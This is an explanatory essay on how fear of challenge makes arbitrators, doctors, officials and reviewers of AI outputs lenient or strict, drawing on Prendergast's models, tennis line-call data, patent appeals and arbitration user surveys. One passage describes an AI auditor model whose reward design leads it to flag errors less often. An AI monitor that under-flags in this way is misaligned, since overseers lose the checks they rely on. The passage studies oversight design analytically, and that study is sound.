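# How fear of challenge makes overseers deferential, and what follows for the oversight of AI

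## What does it mean for an overseer to fear challenge?

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to have a private person, the arbitrator, settle it outside the courts, and to accept that person's decision as binding. Suppose a manufacturer is in arbitration with a customer over a faulty production line, and the manufacturer's lawyers ask for three more weeks to file an expert's report. They have asked for more time three times before and got it each time. The arbitrator thinks this request is a delaying tactic, and the customer, who wants to be paid, objects. The arbitrator grants the extension anyway, because if it were refused and the manufacturer lost, the manufacturer could ask a court to annul the decision, arguing that it never had a fair chance to present its side.

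Arbitration lawyers call this due process paranoia, "due process" being their term for a fair procedure before a neutral judge. In *Dispelling due process paranoia*, Singapore's Chief Justice, Sundaresh Menon (2020), traces the phrase to an interviewee in a 2015 survey of arbitration users. The same problem arises outside arbitration. A doctor may order a scan they think is pointless because the patient insists on it and might sue. An official may approve an AI system's recommendation they think is wrong because they would have to explain overruling the system if things went badly.

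An overseer is a person, body or AI model whose job is to permit, refuse or correct what another party does. The overseen party is the person, firm or AI system whose conduct or request the overseer judges; in the example, it is the manufacturer asking for time. A challenge is any later attack on the overseer's decision, whether an appeal, a complaint, a lawsuit, public blame or a request to remove the overseer. Deference means giving way to the overseen party against the overseer's own judgment.

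"Own judgment" here means the overseer's view of the request itself, leaving aside what may later happen to the decision. An arbitrator is deferring if they think a request for more time is baseless but grant it because they would rather lose three weeks than have the decision annulled, even if that choice is sensible. Granting the request because the expert really is ill is not deference. Deference is hard to study because an outsider sees only that the manufacturer got its extension, and has to infer the reason from what arbitrators admit or from how decisions change when the threat of challenge changes.

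Overseers can err by allowing what they should have refused or stopped (wrongful permission) or by refusing or stopping what they should have allowed (wrongful refusal). A deferential decision can still be correct, since the arbitrator's suspicion might be mistaken. But if overseers judge requests better than chance, those who regularly set their judgment aside in the overseen party's favour will permit more than they should. Fear can also lead to wrongful refusal, as when a surgeon turns away a patient whose operation is risky but worthwhile. Which error fear encourages depends largely on which one somebody is likely to challenge.

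### How an arbitrator's decision comes under attack

The arbitrator or panel deciding a case is called the tribunal, and its decision is called the award. Every arbitration also has a seat. The official notes to England's *Arbitration Act 2025* explain this as the place where the arbitration legally occurs, even if the hearings happen elsewhere or online. A German and a Chinese company might choose London as a neutral seat. The choice matters because the courts of the seat can annul the award, which is called set-aside. In England a party can challenge an award for "serious irregularity" that has caused substantial injustice, and the court may send the award back to the tribunal, set it aside or declare it to be of no effect.

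The loser can also challenge the award abroad. If the loser does not pay, the winner usually has to ask a court in the country where the loser keeps its assets to enforce the award. The *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (1958), known as the New York Convention, obliges courts to do so unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, such as that the losing party was "unable to present his case". In its handbook for judges, the International Council for Commercial Arbitration (ICCA, 2024) counts 172 member states of the Convention and stresses that a court hearing such a request has no authority to reopen the merits, so a judge cannot refuse enforcement even if she believes that the arbitrators got the facts or the law wrong.

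In the arbitrator's case, the loser has few ways to attack the reasoning of an award, so its lawyers have every reason to look for a fault in the procedure. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *China Machine New Energy Corp v Jaguar Energy Guatemala LLC and another* (2020) notes that many supposed violations of due process turn out to concern the ordinary running of the case, such as extensions of time, late evidence or the disclosure of documents. A tribunal makes dozens of small decisions on these matters. Phillipa Charles, an arbitration practitioner, said at a London conference covered in SCC Online's *Is Arbitration Getting Worse or Are Courts Getting More Activist* (2026) that tribunals struggle to predict which procedural ruling an unsuccessful party will later rely on. The tribunal also does not always know which country's judges will review the award. A tribunal sitting in England has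 to consider both English law and the law wherever the winner may try to collect, and Wolters Kluwer's *Due Process Paranoia* calls it illusory to expect arbitrators always to have the time to research all of it.

### Four things an overseer may fear

Discussions of due process paranoia tend to treat several fears as one. They are worth separating because a remedy for one may have no effect on the others.

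The most obvious thing an overseer can fear is reversal, where someone with authority over the overseer undoes the decision. For an arbitrator, this means a court setting aside the award or refusing to enforce it. An arbitrator may fear this partly for the parties' sake. If a court annuls the award, they may have to fight the whole dispute again, at far greater cost than a few weeks' delay, so the arbitrator may grant a doubtful extension partly to protect them. Menon reports the view of two commentators that arbitrators "almost uniformly" prefer added cost and delay to a greater risk of an unenforceable award.

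An overseer may also fear having to pay personally if a decision is challenged. English law has long protected arbitrators from being sued over their decisions unless they acted in bad faith. But a party could still apply to court to have an arbitrator removed for apparent bias, and a line of cases suggested that the arbitrator might have to pay the costs of that application. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, warned in its *Review of the Arbitration Act 1996* (2023) that this risk might leave an arbitrator "cowed into complying with a party's demands". Insurance against it was not always available. Under the 2025 Act, arbitrators have since August 2025 had to pay such costs only if they acted in bad faith, though a removed arbitrator may still forfeit fees. Disappointed parties around the world have become more willing to sue arbitrators and arbitral institutions,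 according to a lecture the arbitrator Loretta Malintoppi gave in Singapore, reported in Herbert Smith Freehills' *The Asian Arbitration Lecture* (2020).

Overseers may also fear for their reputation, which for many of them affects future work. Arbitration is usually private, but court proceedings about an award are often public, and an arbitrator named in them may get fewer appointments. This fear does not have to favour the party that makes trouble. Menon argues that parties expect speed as much as procedural care. If so, an arbitrator who indulges every request should lose work too. Whether that happens is an empirical question, because an annulment is publicly tied to the arbitrator's name, whereas an unnecessary five-month delay is easy to blame on the lawyers.

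The remaining fear is of the trouble a challenge brings even when the overseer wins, just as a doctor who wins a lawsuit still has to go through it. A party annoyed by a firm ruling may accuse the arbitrator of bias. As Wolters Kluwer points out, such a challenge is likely to cause more delay and expense than an overly cautious ruling would have, "whether or not it is ultimately successful". The arbitrator in the example can accept a three-week delay or risk spending months answering allegations.

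Wolters Kluwer uses the word "paranoia" only for tribunals that overestimate the risk to their awards; without that mistake, the caution would be "only sensible risk-averseness". The proposed remedy is therefore better information about how rarely courts intervene. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of reversal, but an arbitrator who knows that the odds of a set-aside are tiny can still prefer to avoid an accusation of bias. Giving way does the arbitrator very little harm, because the customer is the one left waiting. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Due Process Paranoia* (2025) argues that a tribunal that repeatedly accepts one side's meritless requests gives that side leverage and ends up treating the parties unequally, which due process exists to prevent.

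### Doctors and the standard of care

Malpractice law lets patients sue doctors and hospitals for harm caused by poor treatment. Most claims are for negligence. Broadly, the patient has to show that the doctor owed them care, that the care fell below an acceptable standard, and that this failure caused an injury. This standard, called the standard of care, is roughly what a reasonably competent practitioner in the same field would have done in the circumstances. A bad outcome is therefore not enough to prove negligence. For example, a doctor can miss a cancer without being negligent if competent colleagues, knowing what the doctor knew at the time, would have missed it too.

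Courts generally learn what competent doctors would have done from other doctors who testify as experts, years later, when the patient's outcome is known. A doctor deciding today whether to order a scan can only guess what a court would consider careless. If enough doctors order a scan they consider unnecessary, it becomes normal practice, and the next doctor who omits it looks careless. Menon cites two arbitration lawyers, Constantine Partasides and Ben Prewett, who describe how repeated concessions in arbitration similarly build up an "inefficient norm" against which courts and parties judge the next complaint.

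Doctors act as overseers when they permit or refuse a patient's request for a scan, an antibiotic or a strong painkiller, but not when they choose between two surgical techniques. Much of defensive medicine, which is care given or withheld mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit, involves choices of the second kind. The medical evidence is valuable because lawsuits against doctors are common enough to measure, but it needs some interpretation before it can be applied to deference. Insurance complicates it further, because when an insurer or a hospital pays the damages, doctors may fear malpractice claims more for the harm to their reputation and the ordeal of the case than for the money.

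### People who review AI outputs

In human review of AI, the AI system is the overseen party, and a person decides what happens to its output. The output may be a score for how likely a benefit claim is to be fraudulent, a recommendation, a reading of an X-ray, or an AI agent's request to delete some files. The reviewer can accept the output or depart from it, which is called an override. Accepting a bad output is wrongful permission, and overriding a good one is wrongful refusal.

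The analogy with arbitration is imperfect because the manufacturer in the opening example can itself go to court, whereas an AI system does not ordinarily bring a formal challenge. Challenges come from the claimant who lost a benefit, the manager who wants to know why the reviewer departed from the recommendation, the company that sold the system, or the press. The reviewer may fear that people will see a bad override as a personal decision but blame the system if an accepted output turns out equally badly. This hypothesis about how people assign blame could be false, since many people would blame a reviewer for failing to catch the system's error.

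People often follow machines out of too much trust rather than fear of blame, a tendency known as automation bias. A reviewer with this bias believes the output, while a deferential reviewer doubts it but signs anyway. Their records will look the same, but the reviewers need different remedies. Training in the system's weaknesses might help the first reviewer but would do little for the second, who already doubts the output.

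### Why overseers are open to challenge at all

An arbitrator whom nobody could challenge would have no reason to fear the manufacturer's lawyers, but could also ignore the manufacturer's evidence or favour an old friend, and the parties would have no remedy. Challenges do catch real failures. Justice Andrew Henshaw of the English Commercial Court said at the same London conference as Charles that most of the rare successful challenges involve a party who had no adequate opportunity to address an issue that later decided the case. Similarly, a patient injured by a careless doctor needs a way to get compensation, and a person wrongly refused a benefit on an AI system's advice needs a way to have the refusal reversed.

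The threat of challenge is also supposed to influence decisions before anyone brings one, for example by making an arbitrator read the file more carefully because a court might look at it later. The threat becomes a problem when it changes a decision without improving it, as when the arbitrator grants time that nobody needs. Granting such requests doesn't fully protect an award from challenge either. Arbitrators owe the parties efficiency as well as fairness, and CMS, a law firm, observes that neglecting efficiency could itself be a ground for attacking an award if the parties' chosen rules demand an efficient procedure.

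Some parties use the threat of challenge to their advantage. In a 2016 lecture summarised by the Centre for International Law in Singapore, CIL (2016), the arbitrator Lucy Reed described due process as a shield against unfair procedure that some lawyers had begun to use as a sword, raising routine complaints in its name to put pressure on tribunals. Norway saw this danger in the 1980s, when the United Nations was drafting its model arbitration law. The draft promised each party a "full" opportunity to present its case. Norway objected that the word might give parties a basis for delaying tactics and proposed "adequate" instead, as Menon relates. The drafters kept "full", but added in their commentary that it did not entitle a party to obstruct the proceedings.

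Telling a genuine complaint of unfairness from a tactical one is harder in a real case than in a lecture. In the *China Machine* case, a contractor challenged an award after losing an arbitration over a power plant in Guatemala. The owners had fenced it off from the site office that held its construction records, and were claiming completion costs that, by the contractor's account, were more than three times the cost of letting it finish. The tribunal allowed the owners to show some documents only to the contractor's outside lawyers and experts, and it refused a second extension for the contractor's expert report. These facts make the complaint of unfairness sound serious, but the tribunal had also told the contractor that it could apply for named employees to see the restricted documents, and the contractor never applied. The Singapore Court of Appeal asked whether the tribunal had acted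 within the range of what a reasonable and fair-minded tribunal might have done, and upheld the award.

The judges could reach that answer only because the contractor was able to bring its complaint. A rule barring such complaints from court would have spared this tribunal some trouble, but it would also have protected a tribunal that really had denied a party its hearing. Abolishing challenge is therefore a poor remedy for deference. It is more useful to ask how the threat of challenge distorts overseers' decisions, and how much of that distortion the law can remove while still letting people correct an overseer who is wrong.

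## When does fear of challenge make an overseer lenient, and when strict?

A benefits official who turns down a deserving applicant will probably face a complaint. If the official pays somebody who doesn't qualify, that person has no reason to report the mistake. An official who wants to stay out of trouble will therefore be tempted to pay in doubtful cases. This is one-sided challenge, where only one of the two errors (here, wrongful refusal) is likely to be challenged.

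The economist Canice Prendergast modeled this temptation mathematically in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003). His "bureaucrats" include police officers deciding whether to arrest someone, immigration officials, and anyone else who controls something another person wants.

### An official, a client and a supervisor

In the model, a client applies for a benefit and is equally likely to deserve it or not. Society gains if the official gives it to a deserving client or withholds it from an undeserving one, and gains nothing from either error. The client knows whether they deserve the benefit, but the official sees only a signal that is correct with probability q, between a half and one. The official can make the signal more accurate by putting in more effort.

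After the official decides, the client either complains or stays silent. The supervisor knows nothing about the case without investigating it, and has announced in advance how often she will investigate when a client complains and how often when a client stays silent. Investigations use resources and always reveal the truth. If the official was wrong, the supervisor reverses the decision and the official pays a penalty, D.

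Clients want the benefit whether or not they deserve it, so those who receive it by mistake don't complain. Those who were rightly refused don't complain either, because complaining takes a little effort and an investigation would only confirm the refusal. Every complaint in the model therefore comes from a client who was wrongly refused.

Suppose the signal indicates that the client should not get the benefit. Let c be the chance that the supervisor investigates a wrongful refusal, and a the chance that the supervisor investigates a wrongful permission. If the official refuses, the refusal is wrong with probability 1 − q, so the expected penalty is (1 − q)cD. If the official gives way, the permission is wrong with probability q, and the expected penalty is qaD. The official will refuse honestly only if

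(1 − q)c ≤ qa.

D drops out because a harsher penalty makes both choices more frightening in the same proportion. Harsher penalties therefore won't make an official who fears only penalties any firmer.

A supervisor who takes each case on its merits tends to break this condition. Investigating a complaint is always worthwhile because it is sure to uncover an error, whereas checking approvals mostly turns up correct decisions. Prendergast compares checking approvals to a police chief sampling all the people whom officers did not arrest. In his main numerical case, the cost of investigating rises with the square of how often the supervisor does it, and the cheapest way to correct errors is to investigate every complaint and a share 1 − q of approvals. With those values, the condition becomes 1 ≤ q, so no official who is less than certain would refuse honestly.

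### How sure must an overseer be before refusing?

The condition can be turned into a refusal threshold, meaning how sure an overseer must be that refusal is right before refusing. The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration and are not Prendergast's. An overseer who cares only about penalties refuses when they are surer than

c / (c + a).

If both errors are equally likely to be discovered, the threshold is 50%, which is the right level when they do equal harm. If an investigation follows 90% of wrongful refusals but only 10% of wrongful permissions, the threshold rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%.

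An overseer who is 80% sure that a request should be refused will then grant it, because refusing is more likely to bring a penalty. The chance is 18% for refusing (a 20% chance of being wrong, times a 90% chance that a wrong refusal is penalized) and 8% for granting (an 80% chance of being wrong, times a 10% chance that a wrong approval is penalized). The overseer expects four out of five such approvals to be mistakes.

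### What a supervisor can do about it

Prendergast derives four responses that a well-run bureaucracy would adopt, all of which look like faults from outside.

It would ignore some valid complaints. In the invented example, an overseer who is 80% sure becomes willing to refuse once c, the chance that a wrongful refusal is investigated, falls from 0.9 to 0.4. This has a serious drawback, because 60% of wrongful refusals would then go uninvestigated, up from 10%. *Bureaucratic Responses*, a later paper by Prendergast (2016), goes further. It argues that bureaucracies ignore their clients' most credible complaints because many of their services have no price.

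It would also audit quiet cases more often than seems necessary. Raising a from 0.1 to 0.225 restores honest refusal at 80% without ignoring any complaints, but the supervisor then has to check more than twice as many approvals.

The best policy in the model mixes the two, and it can be close to the cheapest policy. For an official who is right 80% of the time, Prendergast's formulas give an investigation rate of 95% for complaints and 24% for approvals, compared with 100% and 20% under the cheapest policy. For one who is right only 53% of the time, the rates are about 71% and 63%, compared with 100% and 47%. An official with little idea of the right answer has more to fear from a complaint, so the supervisor has to ignore a larger share of the valid complaints about incompetent officials than about competent ones. Below 53%, the supervisor does better to drop the penalties and accept that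 officials will make no effort.

Another response is delay, because officials who spend longer on a case become surer of the answer and so have less to fear from refusing. In the invented example, an overseer who waits until they are 91% sure will refuse, even though nothing about the investigations has changed. Prendergast shows that the supervisor will want officials to take longer than the improvement in their decisions alone would justify. Delay doesn't help the arbitrator in the production-line dispute, because it is what the manufacturer wants.

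Finally, oversight becomes biased against clients. Compared with the policy that would be best if officials were fearless, the supervisor corrects too few wrongful refusals and reverses too many wrongful permissions. The bias is slight for the official who is right 80% of the time, with clients getting the benefit in about 57% of cases instead of 58%. Even with this bias, the bureaucracy grants the benefit too often, because only half of clients deserve it.

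These results show what a sensible supervisor would do, but that doesn't establish why real bureaucracies are slow and unresponsive. Understaffing would produce the same symptoms, and Prendergast says he does not mean to excuse every kind of inefficiency. The underlying prediction, that officials retreat when complaints become more dangerous to them, is easier to test. Prendergast has tested it on the Los Angeles police, and Clare Leaver has tested it on regulators.

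### Overseers who care about being right

Most overseers dislike making mistakes even when nobody finds out. Let B be the loss that an overseer feels from any error, discovered or not. The threshold becomes

(B + cD) / (2B + (c + a)D).

If B equals D, and the investigation rates are still 90% and 10%, the threshold falls from 90% to about 63%. An overseer who is 80% sure will refuse even with a much weaker conscience, as long as B is more than a sixth of D.

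A larger penalty now makes the overseer more lenient. If B stays at 1 and D rises from 1 to 10, the threshold for refusing rises from 63% to 83%, so an overseer who is 80% sure would have refused before but now gives way. Prendergast says in Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* that "increasing oversight can backfire in bureaucracies" because officials may respond by staying out of trouble.

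Penalties also have a useful effect. In Prendergast's model, officials work to improve their information because they face penalties, and an official with better information is more often sure enough to refuse. Whether a harsher penalty makes decisions better or worse depends on which effect is larger, and the threshold formula alone is not enough to determine that.

### When every refusal brings trouble

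Prendergast's argument relies heavily on the assumption that investigators never err. He adopts it to rule out what he calls "nuisance complaints", in which a client who was rightly refused complains anyway, hoping the investigator will get it wrong. Such complaints are a large part of the worry in arbitration, and they burden even an arbitrator who defeats them.

This can be added to the example as a fixed cost, K, that the overseer bears for every refusal, right or wrong:

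(B + cD + K) / (2B + (c + a)D).

If an overseer has no conscience (B = 0), faces a penalty of 10 and loses 1 for each refusal, and the investigation rates are the same as before, the threshold is now 100%. This overseer never strictly prefers to refuse, even when certain that the request is baseless. The expected loss from granting it is at most 1 (a 10% chance of losing 10), and the loss from refusing is always at least 1.

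The supervisor can no longer make the overseer more willing to refuse by ignoring complaints, because the overseer loses 1 for each refusal even if the supervisor never penalises a wrongful one (c = 0). More auditing still works, but a has to rise to 0.35 before the overseer who is 80% sure becomes willing to refuse, compared with 0.225 when groundless complaints do the overseer no harm. A strong enough conscience also works, since setting B at 10 lowers the threshold to 67%.

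So Prendergast's first remedy fails in arbitration, where the term "due process paranoia" comes from, at least for overseers who mainly fear the bother of a challenge. For them, groundless challenges have to become rarer or less trouble to deal with, which is one purpose of the legal rules on immunity and costs.

### When the same fear makes overseers strict

The same formula can also make an overseer strict. Swapping the two investigation rates, so that 10% of wrongful refusals and 90% of wrongful permissions come to light, lowers the refusal threshold from 90% to 10%. An overseer who thinks there is only a 20% chance that refusal is right will now refuse, even though four in five such requests are sound. A bridge inspector is in roughly this position. If a bridge that the inspector passed collapses, everyone will ask who passed it, but if the inspector closes a safe bridge, the drivers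 who take a detour may never learn of the mistake.

Here, an overseer is lenient if they refuse only when much more than 50% sure that refusal is right, and strict if they refuse when less than 50% sure. A 50% threshold is right when wrongful permission and wrongful refusal do equal harm. If wrongful permission does four times as much harm, an overseer should refuse when only 20% sure, and doing so isn't timid.

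Doctors who use AI tools can face the reverse asymmetry, where relying on the tool carries extra liability and ignoring it does not. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a rule that makes doctors liable if they rely on a tool that performs unequally across groups and a disadvantaged patient gets the wrong treatment as a result. Doctors may then stop using the tool for the patients the rule is meant to protect, even where it would help them. In the model, if liability is high enough, the tool's maker invests in accuracy for those patients and doctors go back to using it. An overseer's threshold can therefore depend on how the overseen party responds to it, which Prendergast's model leaves out.

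The designer of an AI overseer can set the asymmetry directly. In Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, one AI model answers a problem and another, the auditor, decides whether to flag the answer as wrong. During training the auditor earns a reward for each error it catches, loses points for each false alarm, and pays a cost for every flag. Rearranging their equation shows that flagging pays when the chance of an error exceeds

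(false-alarm penalty + flagging cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm penalty).

This has the same form as the threshold for human overseers, with the penalty for each flag in place of K. With a catch reward of 1 and a false-alarm penalty of 9, an auditor would flag an answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be wrong, even if there were no penalty for flagging itself. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that punishing the answering model harder can weaken the auditor. If nearly all answers are good, flagging brings mostly penalties and false alarms, so the auditor learns to flag less. Their solution is to keep adjusting the rewards during training.

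### The cost of a reversal matters as well as the chance

The invented example gives both errors the same penalty, but real reversals can differ in how unpleasant they are. Professional tennis shows the effect of this difference unusually clearly. From 2006, players could challenge a line call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system, check it on a screen in front of the crowd. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares officials' original calls with and without the threat of review, which was possible because Hawk-Eye had already been recording where balls landed at some tournaments.

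An "out" call stops play, much like a refusal, while an "in" call lets play continue. Correcting a wrong "in" call usually settles who won the point. After a wrong "out" call, the umpire must also decide whether to award the point or replay it, which may start another argument.

Officials became more lenient. For balls landing up to 20 millimetres outside the line, wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, and for balls the same distance inside it, wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Yet within 100 millimetres of the line, reviews overturned 34% of wrong "in" calls and only 22% of wrong "out" calls. If officials had feared both reversals equally, the formula would have predicted a shift towards "out". The shift towards "in" makes sense if having an "out" call overturned is considerably worse for them. On that reading, whether fear makes officials lenient or strict depends on the chance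 of a challenge multiplied by how bad being overturned would be for them.

The tournaments did not adopt review at random, and when Almog and colleagues compared only events they observed both with and without it, the shift was somewhat smaller and no longer statistically significant. But the pattern also appeared within matches: after the screen showed that an "out" call was wrong, officials called more of the later close balls "in", and this adjustment was larger than the opposite one after a wrong "in" call. Overall accuracy did not worsen, so a supervisor who tracked only total errors would have missed the change.

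### When complaints make overseers better

Complaints do not always distort decisions. A patient who wants the right diagnosis will object if the doctor misses a tumour and also if the doctor treats one that isn't there. Both errors then come to light, so the threshold stays at 50% and the doctor's best protection is to be right. In *Consumers and Agency Problems*, Prendergast (2002) argues that feedback improves decisions when clients want what the overseer's superior wants, and that giving those clients more information always helps. When clients want something else, as with a patient set on a strong painkiller, feedback can leave everyone worse off on balance, and it may be sensible to restrict complaints.

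Unfortunately, overseers tend to work in the second kind of setting. If clients reliably chose what was best for society as well as themselves, there would be little need for an overseer, and in the 2003 model it is better to let such clients choose. Organisations appoint an overseer because the overseen party's wishes are a poor guide, and those same wishes determine what it complains about. Listening to complaints more is therefore reasonable advice for a shop but doubtful for an immigration office.

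A client who benefits from a wrongful permission won't complain about it, but someone else sometimes can. For example, a crime victim may protest when the police fail to arrest a suspect. Prendergast accepts that his model fits such cases badly. It fits best where the people who lose from a wrongful permission don't know about it or can't organise.

Appeals within the American patent office used to come almost entirely from rejected applicants. A rejected applicant can appeal, but the competitors and customers harmed by a wrongly granted patent may not yet know that it exists. *What Are the Sources of Patent Inflation?* (Ouellette, 2011) reports that in the year to September 2010, the office's appeal board received 12,380 ordinary appeals from rejected applicants. It received 96 cases, less than 1% of the total, of the two types in which somebody might have been contesting a decision to uphold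 a granted patent.

Ouellette accepts that the office probably leans towards granting patents, but fear of appeal is only one possible reason. Other scholars point to the office's funding and to bonuses that reward examiners for granting patents. She rejects a broader theory that one-sided appeals have also loosened patent law itself. Of 324 published appeal-court rulings on whether something deserved a patent, only 25 overturned or set aside a refusal by the office, and later courts cited those 25 less often than the others.

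Congress made challenge less one-sided in 2011 by creating three new procedures for attacking granted patents at the patent office, as Dreyfuss (2015) describes in *Giving the Federal Circuit a Run for Its Money*. In the terms of the example, this raised *a*. But the office can choose whether to hear these challenges, and JD Supra's *Unpacking Appellate Challenges to the USPTO's Discretionary Denial Framework* reports that it has turned away significantly more of them since a 2025 policy change.

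A right to challenge also does little for someone who lacks the resources to use it well. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert 2019) models a trial judge who favours neither side and agrees with the appeal court about the law. Whoever loses can appeal, and more effort makes the loser more likely to find a provable mistake. If the judge's dislike of reversal is strong enough, the judgments favour the side with more resources, because a mistake that hurts that side is more likely to be caught. The gap in resources can be wide. About 25% of plaintiffs in American federal civil cases filed in 2016 had no lawyer, compared with about 3% of defendants.

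Arbitration has the same weakness. The customer in the production-line dispute has the same formal right to challenge the award as the manufacturer, but three more weeks' delay is a much weaker ground for annulment than a refusal to grant more time. An arbitrator worried about the award therefore has more to fear from the manufacturer's objection.

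## Do people who use arbitration find arbitrators too timid?

Arbitrations are usually private, so researchers can't observe enough of them to count how often arbitrators give way to requests like the manufacturer's. The next best method is to ask the people who take part. The School of International Arbitration at Queen Mary University of London surveys them every few years, with sponsorship from White & Case, a law firm that represents clients in arbitrations. The four surveys discussed here were open to almost anyone in the field, including arbitrators, counsel (the lawyers who argue the parties' cases), in-house counsel (lawyers on the staff of a company or government) and employees of the institutions that administer arbitrations.

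### How the complaint got its name

People complained about weak arbitrators before the problem had a name. Building's *Survey shows experts brought in to decide commercial disputes score 50% disappointment* reports that half of the respondents to the school's 2010 survey said they were disappointed with arbitration decisions. They listed failure to control the process as one of the faults.

The interviewee who coined the phrase "due process paranoia" was one of 105 people interviewed for Queen Mary University of London's *2015 International Arbitration Survey* (2015), which also drew 763 questionnaires. The survey defines it as "a perceived reluctance by tribunals to act decisively in certain situations" for fear that a party will challenge the award by arguing that it never had the chance to present its case fully. This definition describes what arbitrators do and explains why they do it,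 but counsel can observe only what they do.

Arbitrators' timidity came up repeatedly when the researchers asked what would improve arbitration, according to Hiew's summary of the results, *Bouquets and Brickbats*. The examples were tribunals repeatedly extending deadlines, admitting new evidence late, and tolerating other disruptive behaviour by counsel. Many respondents thought this caution was partly to blame for arbitration's cost and slowness. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog, interviewees also thought the risk of a successful challenge was too small to justify this caution.

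Menon quotes arbitrators themselves describing this timidity as "both problematic and commonplace". This is stronger evidence than the same complaint from counsel, because arbitrators know their own reasons and have little to gain from calling their profession timid. But an arbitrator who calls timidity commonplace may be thinking of colleagues, whose reasons they know no better than anyone else does.

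### Bolder arbitrators, or more powerful ones?

The *2018 International Arbitration Survey*, by Queen Mary University of London and White & Case, drew on 922 questionnaires and 142 interviews. Respondents could suggest, in their own words, a change that would make arbitration more efficient. Some proposed an early meeting to plan the case, limits on the length of written submissions, or more use of technology, but the most prominent theme was how arbitrators run cases. Many respondents wanted arbitrators to be bolder and to impose financial penalties on lawyers who stall.

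The report's summary calls due process paranoia "one of the main issues" that users believe make arbitration less efficient. The chapter behind it makes a weaker claim. It says that a "considerable number" of respondents want arbitrators to have broader powers and use them better, and that "a number" of respondents and interviewees name due process paranoia as a probable reason for arbitrators' passivity. The researchers give no count of either group. Someone who read only the summary could easily believe that most users see arbitrators' fear as the problem.

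A number of counsel and arbitrators argued vigorously that it is misleading to attribute arbitrators' conduct to paranoia, because arbitrators should be confident that the courts of the seat will support them. Some added that parties choose certain seats partly because the judges there leave procedure to the tribunal.

This objection is a weak argument that arbitrators aren't afraid, because they could be afraid without good reason. It is stronger as a claim about experienced arbitrators, who presumably know how rarely judges interfere. If they are still slow to refuse requests, something other than fear of annulment may be holding them back. The researchers suggested, as a compromise, that the problem might arise more when the winner may have to enforce the award in a country whose courts are less supportive, but they did not test this. Court records are a better guide than opinion to the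 size of the risk.

In the same survey, 45% of respondents chose "lack of effective sanctions during the arbitral process" as one of the three worst characteristics of arbitration, second only to cost, at 67%. Hiew gives a figure of 46% for 2015. Sanctions here are penalties that a tribunal can use against a party or its lawyers for wasting time. The researchers attributed the complaint both to arbitrators who are reluctant to impose sanctions and to arbitrators who lack suitable ones. The 45% therefore doesn't measure timidity alone, because it includes people whose complaint is that the rules give arbitrators too little power to penalise delay.

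Queen Mary University of London and White & Case's *2021 International Arbitration Survey*, based on 1,218 questionnaires and 198 interviews, partly separates the two. Asked to choose up to three changes that would make other arbitral institutions or rules more attractive, 21% of respondents chose rules that give arbitrators extensive powers to manage cases, including robust sanctions. Several respondents felt that arbitrators were still too cautious. One interviewee said that this "timid" approach gives clients a bad impression of arbitration, and others described arbitrators who failed to deal with "guerrilla tactics", meaning attempts to obstruct or derail a case. The survey concluded that the main concern was arbitrators' reluctance to use the powers they already had. Some interviewees had made the same point in 2015.

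If they are right, giving arbitrators more powers will achieve little unless the new rules also make them feel safer. Kluwer Arbitration Blog suggests that rules requiring speed can do this, because parties who adopt them have agreed to a fast procedure and are poorly placed to complain about it. Georg Scherpf, a reader commenting below the article, was less hopeful. He wrote that arbitrators hesitate to exclude late evidence even when the parties have adopted rules that allow it, because they fear that a court will set aside the award. This is only one reader's impression, but it is relevant here because the arbitrators he describes clearly have the power and still don't use it.

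Users also say they want less procedure. In 2021 the researchers asked respondents to imagine themselves as a party or counsel and choose what they would give up for a cheaper or faster arbitration. The most common choice was unlimited written submissions (61%), followed by oral hearings on procedural issues (38%) and the exchange of documents (27%). An arbitrator who took these answers as permission to be stricter would have little protection, because people answering a questionnaire have no case to lose. The manufacturer's lawyers could sincerely tell a researcher that submissions are too long and still object when a tribunal cuts theirs short.

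### Who gets the blame

Queen Mary University of London and White & Case's *2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025) is the largest of the four, with 2,402 questionnaires and 117 interviews. Respondents had to choose which of five behaviours harms efficiency most.

| Behaviour | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Counsel taking an adversarial rather than a collaborative approach | 24% |
| Arbitrators failing to manage the case proactively | 23% |
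| Counsel "over-lawyering", for example with very long submissions | 22% |
| Very late or very long awards | 16% |
| Excessive procedural formalities | 15% |

Adding these up, the researchers blame counsel for 46% and arbitrators for 39%. The arbitrators' total includes late and overlong awards, which have little to do with whether an arbitrator dares to refuse a request.

The answers varied with the respondent's job. Among counsel, 28% chose arbitrators' lack of proactive management, while 35% of arbitrators chose over-lawyering. In-house counsel, who have to explain delays to their employers, were more likely than respondents overall to choose late or long awards (23%). The most experienced respondents, with more than 30 arbitrations in the previous five years, mostly blamed counsel, with 28% choosing over-lawyering and 27% adversarial conduct. This may be because they are better judges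 of the matter, or because many of them are arbitrators.

Counsel and arbitrators may both be right. Lawyers who file 300 pages where 50 would do are wasting time, and so is a tribunal that lets them. Respondents to the school's 2010 survey took roughly this view. As Queen Mary University of London and White & Case recalled in 2018, they thought the parties did most to lengthen proceedings, but the tribunal was best placed to keep them short by enforcing the timetable.

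In the 2025 interviews, several counsel, arbitrators and other users wanted arbitrators to be more "decisive and courageous", particularly about procedure. The researchers concluded that greater efficiency would require more courage from both arbitrators and counsel, who might have to stand up to their own clients. One arbitrator said lawyers should resist pressure to fill their final written arguments with repetition.

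Calls for courage imply that arbitrators are afraid, but interviewees also said that "some arbitrators are too busy to be proactive". An arbitrator with too many cases may grant an extension because it takes two minutes, whereas refusing requires reading the correspondence and writing out reasons. This looks like fear from the outside but needs a different remedy, since telling overworked arbitrators that courts rarely annul awards won't give them more time. Some in-house counsel suggested bonuses and penalties that would encourage arbitrators to take fewer cases.

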